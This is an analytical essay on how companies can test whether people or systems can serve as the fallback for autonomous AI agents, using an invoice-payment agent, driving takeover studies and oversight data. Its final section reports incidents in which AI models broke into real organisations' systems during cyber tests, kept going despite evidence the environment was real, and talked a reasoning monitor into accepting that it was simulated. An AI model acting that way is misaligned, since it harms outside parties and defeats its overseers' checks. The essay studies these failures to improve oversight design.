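| Reading and matching | A1, A2 | The agent misreads an amount | A rule that compares the invoice with its purchase order | The system, which leaves the invoice unpaid until morning | T4 |
| Drafting a query | A3 | The draft is wrong | The clerk who reads it | Not applicable, because the clerk sends it | T0 |
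| Changing bank details | A5 | The new account belongs to a thief | The clerk, who phones the supplier | The clerk, before the change takes effect | T2 |
| Releasing payment | A9 | The agent crashes partway through the night | An alarm after ten minutes without a signal | The clerk on call | T3 |

Reading invoices gets the highest tier, T4, because it's the easiest action to leave undone. T4 requires a safe state, which here is doing nothing. If the agent can't make sense of an invoice, the invoice stays in the queue and the finance team finds it at eight.

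The class for changing bank details is misleading. The closest example in the draft is an update to customer records, which counts as reversible because it is an internal write. A clerk can restore the old account number in a few seconds, but that won't recover the €48,000 sent to the new one. The wholesaler should treat the change as seriously as the payment that follows it.

The clerk who approves the change has plenty of time and the right access, and checking their skill is fairly simple. They have to call the supplier on the number already on file, because a thief who sent the email would answer the number given in it.

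So far, the agent has phoned the clerk at 3 a.m. whenever it held an invoice because of a new account number. The fourth step shows that this call is pointless, because at that hour the clerk can only hold the payment, which the agent has already done. The system is the better fallback for this failure, with a note for the finance team, and the wholesaler can keep night calls for problems that somebody can solve at night.

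A crash may be such a problem. Suppose the agent's server fails after payment 90 and restarts itself half an hour later. If the agent kept no reliable record, it may then pay 90 suppliers twice. The alarm sounds after ten minutes and the clerk may take another fifteen to answer. That leaves five minutes to log in from home and suspend the agent's access to the bank. The clerk also has to know to do this, since many people's first instinct would be to restart the agent.

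Five minutes is too tight. If the wholesaler sets the server to stay off until a person restarts it, the crashed agent can do no further harm and the 60 unpaid invoices can wait until eight, so nobody would have to get up. Releasing payments could then become T4 if tests confirm that the agent does stop. Until then it stays at T3, for the same reason that a car that can usually stop itself stays at SAE Level 3.

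The records may still contradict the wholesaler's declaration. If the phone log shows that the clerk once took forty minutes to answer an alarm, the wholesaler doesn't have the fallback it declared and has to fix the rota or change the level.

### What one level for the whole agent would hide

The invoice agent now has four different levels, but a Profile has room for only one tier, and no rule for choosing it works well. If the Profile listed the highest, T4, the finance director would conclude that the agent needs nobody. Listing the lowest, T0, would make it seem that a person does all the work. T3 best describes the agent's main job but leaves out the clerk who has to approve bank details during the day. Averaging or ranking the levels makes no sense because they refer to different jobs for different people.

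Hsu and colleagues' own payments example avoids the problem. It is a T2 agent that a bank uses for payments that have run into difficulties. The agent may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but software blocks it from moving funds, and its Profile also prohibits it from contacting outsiders. Because its most consequential actions are ruled out, a single tier describes it quite well. The wholesaler can't block its agent from moving funds, because it bought the agent for that purpose.

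Assigning a level to each action solves this, much as J3016 assigns a level to each feature of a car. The list of levels takes more space than a single level, but it is short for most agents, and the people who have to be ready to take over need to read only one or two lines.

A single risk rating leaves out even more. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, reviewers score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a 3 on any of them makes the whole agent high-risk. The invoice agent would score 3 for its authority to carry out transactions and 3 for taking irreversible actions, but so would a crude program that can only pay the monthly rent. Both would be high-risk whether or not anyone was on call. That caution may be right for deciding which agents to review first, but the rating doesn't help anyone schedule people to be on call.

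### When approvals become a reflex

Suppose the clerk approved all 200 changes to bank details last quarter, most within four seconds. The declared level is T2, which depends on real approval. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show that people consistently accept proposals reflexively, they reclassify the deployment as T3, even if its settings require approval.

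The Profile distinguishes an agent's declared level from its effective one and uses records to determine which applies. This improves on J3016, under which a driver's inattention does not change the car's level.

But the effective level, T3, is the wrong one. At T3, the agent asks for help when it is uncertain, and a person then takes over. The wholesaler's agent instead asks for approval of every change to bank details in the same way, so nothing distinguishes the thief's account number from the others. The fallback at T3 is also still a person, here the clerk who has not looked at the changes for three months. This repeats the Level 2 fault in a milder form, because the inattentive person is now the nominal fallback instead of the nominal approver.

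It also creates a bad incentive. T3 requires fewer approvals than T2, so a company that finds approvals expensive could let its clerks approve actions without checking them for a few months, then cite the logs to justify the change.

Hsu and colleagues have a partial answer. They warn that the person supervising at T3 tends to become slow and disengaged, and they would test the handover, including whether the agent calls the person at the right moments and how soon the person is in competent control. A deployment that drifted up from T2 would presumably fail those tests, but the rule on reflexive approval doesn't require a deployment to pass them before it is classified as T3.

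U is the better status in the meantime, because Hsu and colleagues propose treating claims without evidence as unprofiled, to stop companies from classifying themselves too favourably. By that standard, a clerk who approves everything can't support a claim to T2 or T3, since there is no evidence that the clerk works as a fallback. The draft's table defines U more narrowly, however. It reserves U for deployments whose fallback, limits or permitted actions nobody has specified, and the wholesaler has specified all of these.

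The wholesaler would then have three ways out of U. It could make the approvals real checks again, for example by requiring the clerk to record whom they phoned, and return to T2. It could program the agent to call the clerk only when something looks wrong, show that the clerk handles those calls well, and claim T3. Or it could have the system refuse every change that fails an independent check, test that refusal, and claim T4. Until it has done one of these, it must suspend this part of the agent's work or put in writing that it accepts a high risk. The agent can keep reading and drafting, since those tasks don't depend on the approvals.

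The main argument against using U this way is that U could become very common. Reviewers tend to check less carefully when an agent is usually right, so a strict rule might remove the level from a large share of T2 deployments, and companies might respond by keeping worse logs. A fast approval can also be careful. A clerk who phones the supplier before opening the approval screen may need only four seconds to click. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns in the logs indicate careful review. They also want protections that stop companies from using the measurements to punish workers.

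These are good reasons to consider more than the clock before changing a level, but they don't justify preferring T3, because that would require evidence about the same clerk.

### Chains of agents and shared platforms

Suppose the wholesaler splits the invoice work between an agent that updates the supplier file and another that pays only the accounts in that file. If the clerk fails to catch a thief's account number, the paying agent finds a match in the file and sends the money, even though neither agent has left its ODD or broken a rule.

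Reviewers using the TrustX framework give a system of several agents the risk tier of its riskiest agent. For the wholesaler, that tier reflects the risk of the agent that pays, but not what the two agents can do together. Hsu and colleagues would instead record how the agents are connected, who may delegate what to whom, and which actions only the whole chain can perform, then test the chain as one system. The wholesaler would therefore assign a level to "paying a supplier at a new account", which is on neither agent's list of actions.

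Some companies let staff build their own agents. Stripe, a payments company, has a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams change their agents continually, so nobody could keep a careful Profile for each one. For such companies, Hsu and colleagues propose a Profile for the platform, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. It might guarantee, for example, that no agent can go above T2 without a defined check and that none can move funds.

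Each agent's own Profile then refers to the platform's Profile and becomes void if the platform breaks its promise, which happens if even one agent is above the ceiling. This is strict but reasonable, since all the agents share the platform's flaws. The ceiling doesn't provide a fallback, so if 300 agents on the platform are at T2, the company still needs people who can give real approvals to all 300.

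### Changes that void a level

A Profile lasts for a limited time, one month in both of the draft's worked examples. Hsu and colleagues list several changes that can end it sooner: a model update, a new ODD, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, a new owner, and new paths for delegation between agents.

Almost all of these are changes to the agent or its setup. A level based on the fallback can also lapse when the agent stays exactly the same:

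- The wholesaler cancels the night rota, or the experienced clerk leaves and a temporary worker takes over the phone.
- The number of invoices grows from 150 a night to 1,500, and the clerk gets ten times as many calls.
- The bank changes its login, so the clerk can no longer suspend the agent's access from home.

Cancelling the rota might count as losing a critical control, but the others could easily go unnoticed. A company should add them to its list and expect to miss some, because the person who changes a rota rarely thinks of it as a change to an AI system. Hsu and colleagues mention an alternative that would help here, in which the Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone confirms or retests it. Asking the finance team each month who is on call would take very little effort.

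### Reception since September 2026

The draft came out of a campaign for common standards. In July, before the draft appeared, MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) urged the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to develop shared autonomy levels, operating contexts, action classes and descriptions of controls. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Hsu co-chairs its financial services working group, which includes several banks.

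No bank or regulator appears to have published a response to the draft or reported using it by early December. The nearest official development is *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that the OCC issued to its bank examiners on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that banks may classify a use of AI by its possible consequences, how much agency they transfer to the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, and may reassess the use after a material change. This is compatible with the Profile, but the framework creates no requirements for banks.

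It has no term for the human's role at the Profile's T3. As Morrison Foerster describes the terms, a human "in the loop" reviews an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop" actively monitors the system and can intervene. The wholesaler's clerk, asleep beside the phone, does neither. A bank that had only these two terms might describe such a clerk as "on the loop", which would lead an examiner to believe that somebody was watching.

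It is therefore still unknown whether the tiers work in practice. Hsu and colleagues propose first checking whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. The invoice agent would be a hard case because one reviewer might call it T3 and another T4, depending on whether each had asked what the server does after a crash.

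## Testing whether a person can act as the fallback

A company that names a clerk as its agent's fallback is predicting that the clerk will act correctly and in time. The company can test that prediction, but the test depends on the clerk's duty.

| Duty | What prompts the person | What to test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent proposes an action and waits | Whether the person rejects wrong proposals | Approving a wrong payment |
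| Watching without alerts | Nothing | Whether the person notices an error that sets off no alarm, and how soon | Missing it, or noticing after the money has left |
| Taking over on request | An alert | Whether the person answers and fixes the problem before it does harm | Not answering, answering too late or doing the wrong thing |

A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. A clerk who answers every 3 a.m. call within five minutes may still approve whatever appears on the screen. Researchers have studied takeovers mostly in cars, and their best data on approvals come from people who use coding agents. They know much less about how well people watch an agent that raises no alarm.

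### How fast and how well drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. In a typical study, a volunteer sits in a simulator and reads or texts while the car drives itself. The car then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. The average take-over time across 520 group means was 2.72 seconds.

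That figure is a poor guide to how much time people need. The group means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, and drivers generally took longer when they had more time, so the times partly reflect how urgent the situation seemed. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest people took, and it excludes drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crashes depend on these extreme cases, and that their analysis can't establish how much time is safe.

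Comparisons within studies are more useful. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, and drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. They were also 1.41 seconds faster when the alert included sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, though only a few studies tested this.

Nearly all of the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Takeover times in real cars can be quite different. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

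A person can respond quickly but badly. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, gave 118 people in a simulator eight seconds to deal with a stationary vehicle in their lane while two faster cars approached in the next lane. A takeover counted as successful only if the driver hit nothing. They adapted the scenario from an earlier study in which 59% of drivers crashed.

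Schnebelen and colleagues left five people out of their analysis because of technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control or not responding. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of which abilities help drivers succeed, but a company testing its fallback has to count people who don't respond as failures.

More warning helps drivers take over safely, up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds, and they warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. A request can also come too late for any driver to respond. In tests of real cars described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars issued the request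 only about half a second before they left their lane.

### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum transition time for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Because it relies on a driver, it is more relevant here than the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which the UN's vehicle forum approved in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

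If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop. It must make the request more insistent within the first four seconds, and it must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

A separate clause of Regulation 157 requires the request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, without giving a number, so the ten seconds are not an estimate of how long drivers need. The car must also keep driving during the transition and avoid any collision it safely can, so the driver in Schnebelen and colleagues' simulator had a harder job than a driver is meant to have under the regulation.

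The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver can act as the fallback before a takeover is needed. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. The wholesaler has no similar check for its clerk, whose phone may have been off since midnight.

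### What carries over to office work

Drivers' takeover times, measured in seconds, don't apply to the clerk. A driver is already in the seat and can look up to see the road, but the clerk may be asleep, and then has to find a laptop, log in and work out from the records what the agent has done. However, an agent can often hold a payment for hours without harm, while a car on a motorway can't safely wait that long.

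Some of the findings are about people more than cars, and these probably carry over to AI agents. Practice makes people faster, a distracting task makes them slower, and a fast answer may be wrong. Under Regulation 157, the system keeps things safe until a person has control, and this basic arrangement also works in an office.

For the invoice agent, the company could stage unannounced alarms at night. It should time how long the clerk takes to suspend the agent's access to the bank, not how long they take to answer the phone. Suppose it runs 20 drills, and the clerk finishes 18 in four minutes each, finishes one in 40 minutes, and sleeps through the other. With a limit of 15 minutes, the fallback failed in two of the 20 drills, even though the average for the 19 answered alarms is about six minutes.

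### How people oversee coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides detailed data on how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in ordinary use. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. New users let it run fully on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

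Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops.) Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't prove that someone caught an error. Claude itself classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. It's also impossible to tell from the data how many errors nobody interrupted.

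Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on handovers, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has much better evidence on missed errors. Users approved 97% of the permission requests Claude Code showed them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

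Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on a practice project, and an employee might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. Still, real reviewers could catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and miss most of them. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the check misses 11% of the commands, and wants more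 independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

The same results give a rough idea of how much a person adds to an automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. Real reviewers might do better if they saw only the cases the check let through. But a company that uses both shouldn't assume that the reviewer will catch most of what the check misses.

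Claude Code relies on a person in one situation. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. A user who rarely gets such requests may read them more carefully than the testers did, but the study didn't measure this.

### What approval records can show

Hsu and colleagues would take approval times, edits and rejections from the logs as their indicators. These are easy to collect, but all three can be misleading.

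Comparing a clerk's approval times across invoices is more informative than looking at a single time, because a long approval may mean that the clerk read the invoice carefully or that they were away from their desk. If a clerk spends four seconds on both a routine stationery order and a first payment to a new account, they probably aren't adjusting their attention to the risk.

An edit shows that somebody read at least part of a proposal, but they may only have corrected the spelling. A payment often has nothing to edit, since it is either right or wrong.

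Rejection rates are the most tempting measure and perhaps the most misleading. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake. The rejection rate is then:

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose the reviewer never rejects a correct payment, so *f* is zero. A rejection rate of 0.5% could then mean that the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong and the reviewer catches every error, that the agent gets 1% wrong and the reviewer catches half the errors, or that the agent gets 10% wrong and the reviewer catches one error in twenty.

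The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, which suggests that they engage more with plans, but someone may reject a good plan because they wanted something else. Without the planted commands, nobody could have told how much of the approval was reflexive.

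### When the agent improves and the reviewer doesn't

Reviewers tend to get worse as automation improves, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. In a hypothetical case, a clerk reviews 400 payments a day, and the company then installs a better agent.

| | Old agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that are wrong | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong payments per day | 4 | 0.4 |
| Share of wrong payments the clerk catches | 50% | 10% |
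| Wrong payments stopped | 2 a day | 0.04 a day, or one every 25 days |
| Wrong payments that go through | 2 a day | 0.36 a day, or about one every three days |

The company is better off with the new agent, but almost none of the improvement comes from the clerk. Without review, 0.4 wrong payments a day would go through instead of 0.36. If each review takes 30 seconds, the company pays for about 83 hours of reviewing for every wrong payment the clerk stops.

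The clerk is also much less useful if something goes wrong with the agent. Suppose an update pushes the error rate back up to 1%. Until the clerk becomes more careful again, 3.6 wrong payments a day will go through, compared with 2 under the old agent. A fallback matters most in this situation, and the company could not have told from the daily totals that it no longer had a good one.

### Testing with planted errors

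A planted-error test, which Hsu and colleagues also suggest, measures the catch rate directly because the company knows how many errors it planted. The company inserts wrong payments among the real ones, records whether the reviewer rejects each one, and has software block any that the reviewer misses.

If a reviewer catches all 29 of 29 planted errors, the result supports a catch rate above 90% at 95% confidence. A reviewer with a true catch rate of exactly 90% would catch all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and a worse reviewer would be even less likely to. If the reviewer misses one error, the same claim requires 45 catches out of 46. Supporting a catch rate above 99% requires 299 out of 299.

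At one planted error per working day, 29 errors take about six weeks, which is affordable. The calculation assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of catching each error, and in practice several things can break that assumption:

- **The errors are too easy.** Catching 29 payments with an extra zero says little about whether the clerk would notice a changed account number. The company should plant the kinds of error it relies on the clerk to catch, and report the results for each kind.
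- **The errors come at the wrong time.** Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a test that plants errors only in the morning will flatter the reviewer.
- **The test changes the reviewer.** With the better agent above, one planted error a day would more than triple the errors that the clerk sees. They may become more alert for that reason alone, and relax when the test ends.
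- **The result belongs to someone else.** If five clerks share the 29 errors, the company learns about the group and very little about the one who works on Fridays.

A practical solution to the third problem is to keep planting errors indefinitely. The clerk then works under the same conditions as in the test, and the company notices if the catch rate falls.

The method can also test a supervisor, if the planted error triggers no alert and the company records how long the supervisor takes to notice it. For a person who takes over on request, each drill counts as one trial. Claiming 90% reliability requires 29 successes in a row, which would take almost seven months at one drill a week, so few companies will be able to make that claim about a night clerk from drills alone.

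### How many people handovers need

A fallback who passes every drill can still fail because they are busy with someone else's problem. The average number of people handling handovers equals the number of handovers per hour multiplied by the average hours each one takes.

In another hypothetical case, the agent hands over 3% of its 400 daily payments, which is 12 in an eight-hour day, or 1.5 an hour. Each takes a clerk an average of 20 minutes, mostly on the phone to the supplier. This work therefore occupies an average of 0.5 clerks at a time, so one clerk seems to be plenty.

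But handovers don't arrive at even intervals. If their arrival times and lengths are random (with lengths following an exponential distribution, as in the standard queueing model), 34% will wait more than 15 minutes with one clerk, and about 3% with two. A company that promises an answer within 15 minutes therefore needs two clerks, even though the handovers add up to only half of one clerk's work.

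Even two clerks can't keep up if a fault in the agent produces all 12 requests at once. At 20 minutes each, the last two payments would wait 100 minutes before anyone looked at them. Starting all 12 within 15 minutes would take 12 clerks, which is too expensive, so the agent has to be able to hold the payments safely while they wait.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy for reflexive approval is an automated check that handles routine decisions. Besides testing planted commands, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. The evidence also comes from coding, where a check can often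 recognise a dangerous command from its text. A thief's account number looks like any other, so the wholesaler's rule compares it with the supplier file.

Asking people less often probably helps, but not enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sensibly proposes reserving human approval for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. But Bahidika tried the framework on records of past incidents, which can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors under it. Anthropic similarly recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its own experiment is a reason to test first whether those users can spot dangerous changes.

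The driving experiments support using audible alerts, practice and enough time for handovers. But practice may not improve judgement. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a study in which hands-on training made drivers take over faster but didn't improve how they looked at the road. Drills for the night clerk should therefore include problems that need different responses, so the clerk has to find out what is wrong before acting.

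People also get less practice as agents improve. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when an action meets a defined hazard, for example by making them investigate before they can approve it. They say this may be necessary. It may work, but they don't present it as a tested remedy.

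### When to stop claiming a human fallback

The company should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the tests, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The right catch rate depends on the possible harm. At a 90% catch rate, one in ten attempted thefts of €48,000 would still succeed, which the wholesaler may or may not be able to afford. A rate of 13.6% would be too low for any payment that matters.

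A company should no longer claim that a person is the fallback if any of the following is true:

- The person's catch rate or drill results fall below the level set in advance.
- Nobody has tested the people who currently do the job, on the current version of the agent.
- The person lacks the time, information or access to prevent the harm.
- More handovers arrive than the people on duty can answer in time.

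The second condition is the strictest, and it may seem excessive for small companies. They could start with a handful of planted errors, since a clerk who misses three out of five clearly can't act as the fallback. If the clerk catches all five, the company should report that this supports only a catch rate above about 55%.

A company that no longer claims the clerk is the fallback can still keep the clerk as a reviewer, because even catching one error in ten is useful. But the company should set the agent's limits as if nobody were checking.

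## Testing an agent that must reach a safe state by itself

If no person can act in time, the system has to be its own fallback, as it is at T4, the highest tier in Hsu and colleagues' scheme. They expect the evidence for a T4 claim to cover halting dangerous actions, limiting the damage, preserving important data, rolling back changes and recovering fully. That list should also include detecting the failure, which has to happen first, and telling a person afterwards.

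### A payment run that fails halfway

Suppose the invoice agent has sent 90 of the night's 150 payments, and its server fails while it is sending the next one.

The separate alarm detects this failure after ten minutes without a signal, which is soon enough because a crashed agent makes no payments. But the alarm would not go off if the agent kept running with an out-of-date supplier file. At its usual pace of about 18 payments an hour, the agent could send many wrong payments before anyone noticed, so a company needs a different detector for that fault.

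Software outside the agent should stop it by cutting off its access to the bank. The stop also has to cancel any payments the agent has scheduled for later in the night, because the bank will send them whether or not the agent is running.

The company can limit the damage in advance. The most it can lose before the agent stops is roughly:

payments per hour × hours until the agent stops × largest payment allowed

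If detecting the fault and stopping takes half an hour, an agent making 18 payments an hour, with a limit of €50,000 each, could pay out up to €450,000. A cap on the total for the night would reduce that figure without faster detection.

Payment 91 is the hardest to sort out. The instruction left the server, but the bank's reply never arrived, so nobody at the wholesaler knows whether the supplier has the money. To prepare for this, the agent should record each payment before sending it and again when the bank confirms it, and keep the record on a different machine. In the morning, the finance team will find two entries for each of the first 90 payments, one for payment 91 and none for the other 59, so they have only one payment to investigate. If every instruction also has a unique reference, and the bank refuses to process a reference twice, they can simply resend payment 91.

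The agent should undo very little of the run. The 90 payments were correct, and reversing them would leave 90 suppliers unpaid. If the agent marked all 150 invoices as paid when it began, it should reverse the entries for the 59 it never reached. A payment run shouldn't be all-or-nothing, as a group of database changes usually is. Its safe state is a partly finished run with an accurate record of how far it got.

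The last job is to notify the finance team, which the crashed server can't do. A useful message would list the confirmed, uncertain and unsent payments, and the suppliers with deadlines. It should also require a reply, because the team hasn't been notified if no one has read the message by noon.

Some mechanisms for reaching a safe state already exist for other purposes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier outside the model that blocks a dangerous action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company running the agent still has to work out what the agent did before the block.

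### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

A company may be able to undo an agent's action without being able to undo its consequences. For example, an agent can delete an email from every mailbox in its own company, but it can't reverse a decision that a supplier made after reading the email.

Rollback restores the state from before an action. It works for systems the company controls, such as its accounts, and only if nobody has relied on the change in the meantime. A payment has no earlier version to restore, but software suits rollback because the company can keep the last version that worked. Tan's definition of a system that rewrites its own code includes a retained and verified fallback.

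A compensating transaction is a new action, such as a refund, a credit note or a correction, that offsets an earlier one. Both actions stay on the record. Compensation often needs the other party's cooperation, and it can fail. If the agent crashes while requesting refunds for duplicate payments, the company has a second half-finished run to sort out.

| What the agent did wrong | What the company can do | What may remain |
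|---|---|---|
| Made a wrong entry in the accounts | Roll it back | Nothing, if nobody used the entry |
| Paid a genuine supplier twice | Ask for a refund, or deduct it from the next invoice | A delay and an awkward phone call |
| Paid a thief | Ask the bank to recall the money | Most or all of the loss |
| Sent one supplier's prices to another | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient knows the prices |
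| Deleted records that had no backup | Nothing | The whole loss |

How much money the company gets back depends on who received it as well as on the type of action. Hsu and colleagues' action classes would treat both the duplicate payment and the payment to the thief as irreversible, but the genuine supplier, unlike the thief, has a reason to return the money because it wants to keep a customer.

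Delayed release keeps an action cancellable for a while, so neither remedy is needed. If the bank held all 150 payments until 9 a.m., not just those to changed accounts, a crash at 3 a.m. would happen before any payment was sent, and the finance team could cancel or complete the batch when they arrived.

The delay must be longer than the time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do and cancel. It is useless if nothing checks the payments while they wait. It also creates a new risk, because a fault that nobody catches by nine would affect all 150 payments at once. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by releasing the payments in smaller batches.

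Some actions leave no safe state to return to, such as paying a thief, revealing a secret, deleting the only copy of something, or making a regulatory filing that has legal effect. An agent can still qualify for T4 if software blocks such an action whenever a check fails, but the evidence must then show that the block works.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) sets a stricter rule that every act a system executes autonomously must be authorised, audited and reversible. Taken literally, this would prevent an agent from making any payment without approval, including many harmless ones such as the monthly rent. The book also sets a design target of under one minute for fixing a failure, but none of its figures come from a measured pilot.

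### When stopping is dangerous

Both fatal crashes of Teslas that had stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged happened in October 2025. Popa reports that on 6 October, at about 9.25 p.m., a lorry struck a Model 3 in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and knocked it into another lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., a pickup hit a Model 3 from behind in Mesa, Arizona. Tesla's report on the Mesa crash lists a speed of 0 mph, clear weather and no unusual road conditions, according to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026).

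The public record doesn't show why either car stopped. *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Florida troopers couldn't say. Tesla redacted its account of each crash. The software, the drivers or something else may have stopped the cars. The driver is the fallback in a car with Level 2 assistance, so these crashes aren't evidence of how well a Level 4 car reaches its minimal risk condition, but they do show that a stationary car can be in great danger.

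Stopping can be just as harmful in an office. Hsu and colleagues' examples of T4 agents include one that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. If it stops, payments keep arriving. Approving them all would let thieves spend freely, and declining them all would leave customers stranded at petrol stations. A better safe state is a simple backup rule that keeps the service running without the agent, such as approving small purchases at shops the customer has used before.

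A trading agent can create a risk by stopping at the wrong time. Suppose a bank's agent buys shares, then stops before making a second trade that would protect the bank if their price fell. The bank is exposed to a risk it would not have had if the agent had made both trades or neither. The designer has to identify the points at which the agent can safely stop, and make sure it can reach one of them from any other point.

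Safe states can also expire. Holding the €48,000 payment is safe at 3 a.m., but if it is still held at noon, the supplier withholds the delivery. Anyone claiming T4 should therefore specify how long the safe state lasts and who must act before it ends.

### Agents that miss or ignore the signs

An agent can't put itself into a safe state if it doesn't recognise that it has left its operational design domain (ODD). Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are the best public evidence of this failure, though they come from tests and internal use rather than customer deployments.

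In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They were in effect outside their ODD, and there was considerable evidence of this.

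Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and continued its task. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the same model each piece of evidence by itself, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so less well while trying to finish the task. This is another reason to keep the detector separate from the agent.

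Another model, which Anthropic used only for research, did stop as soon as it identified its surroundings as real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same incident, it continued the attack in most of the runs. A company that had seen only the original run would have wrongly concluded that the model could be relied on to stop safely.

In the oldest incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that decides to stop needs a working way to do so, and a designer can easily forget to provide one.

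Anthropic also found weaknesses in its monitors when it tested whether newer ones would have caught the three main incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably. A detector for the invoice agent should compare account numbers and amounts, and ignore the agent's explanation of why a payment is fine.

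These models were working without their usual safeguards on tasks that involved attacking computers, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, enabled internet access deliberately, not by mistake, for its own test of Mythos 5. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

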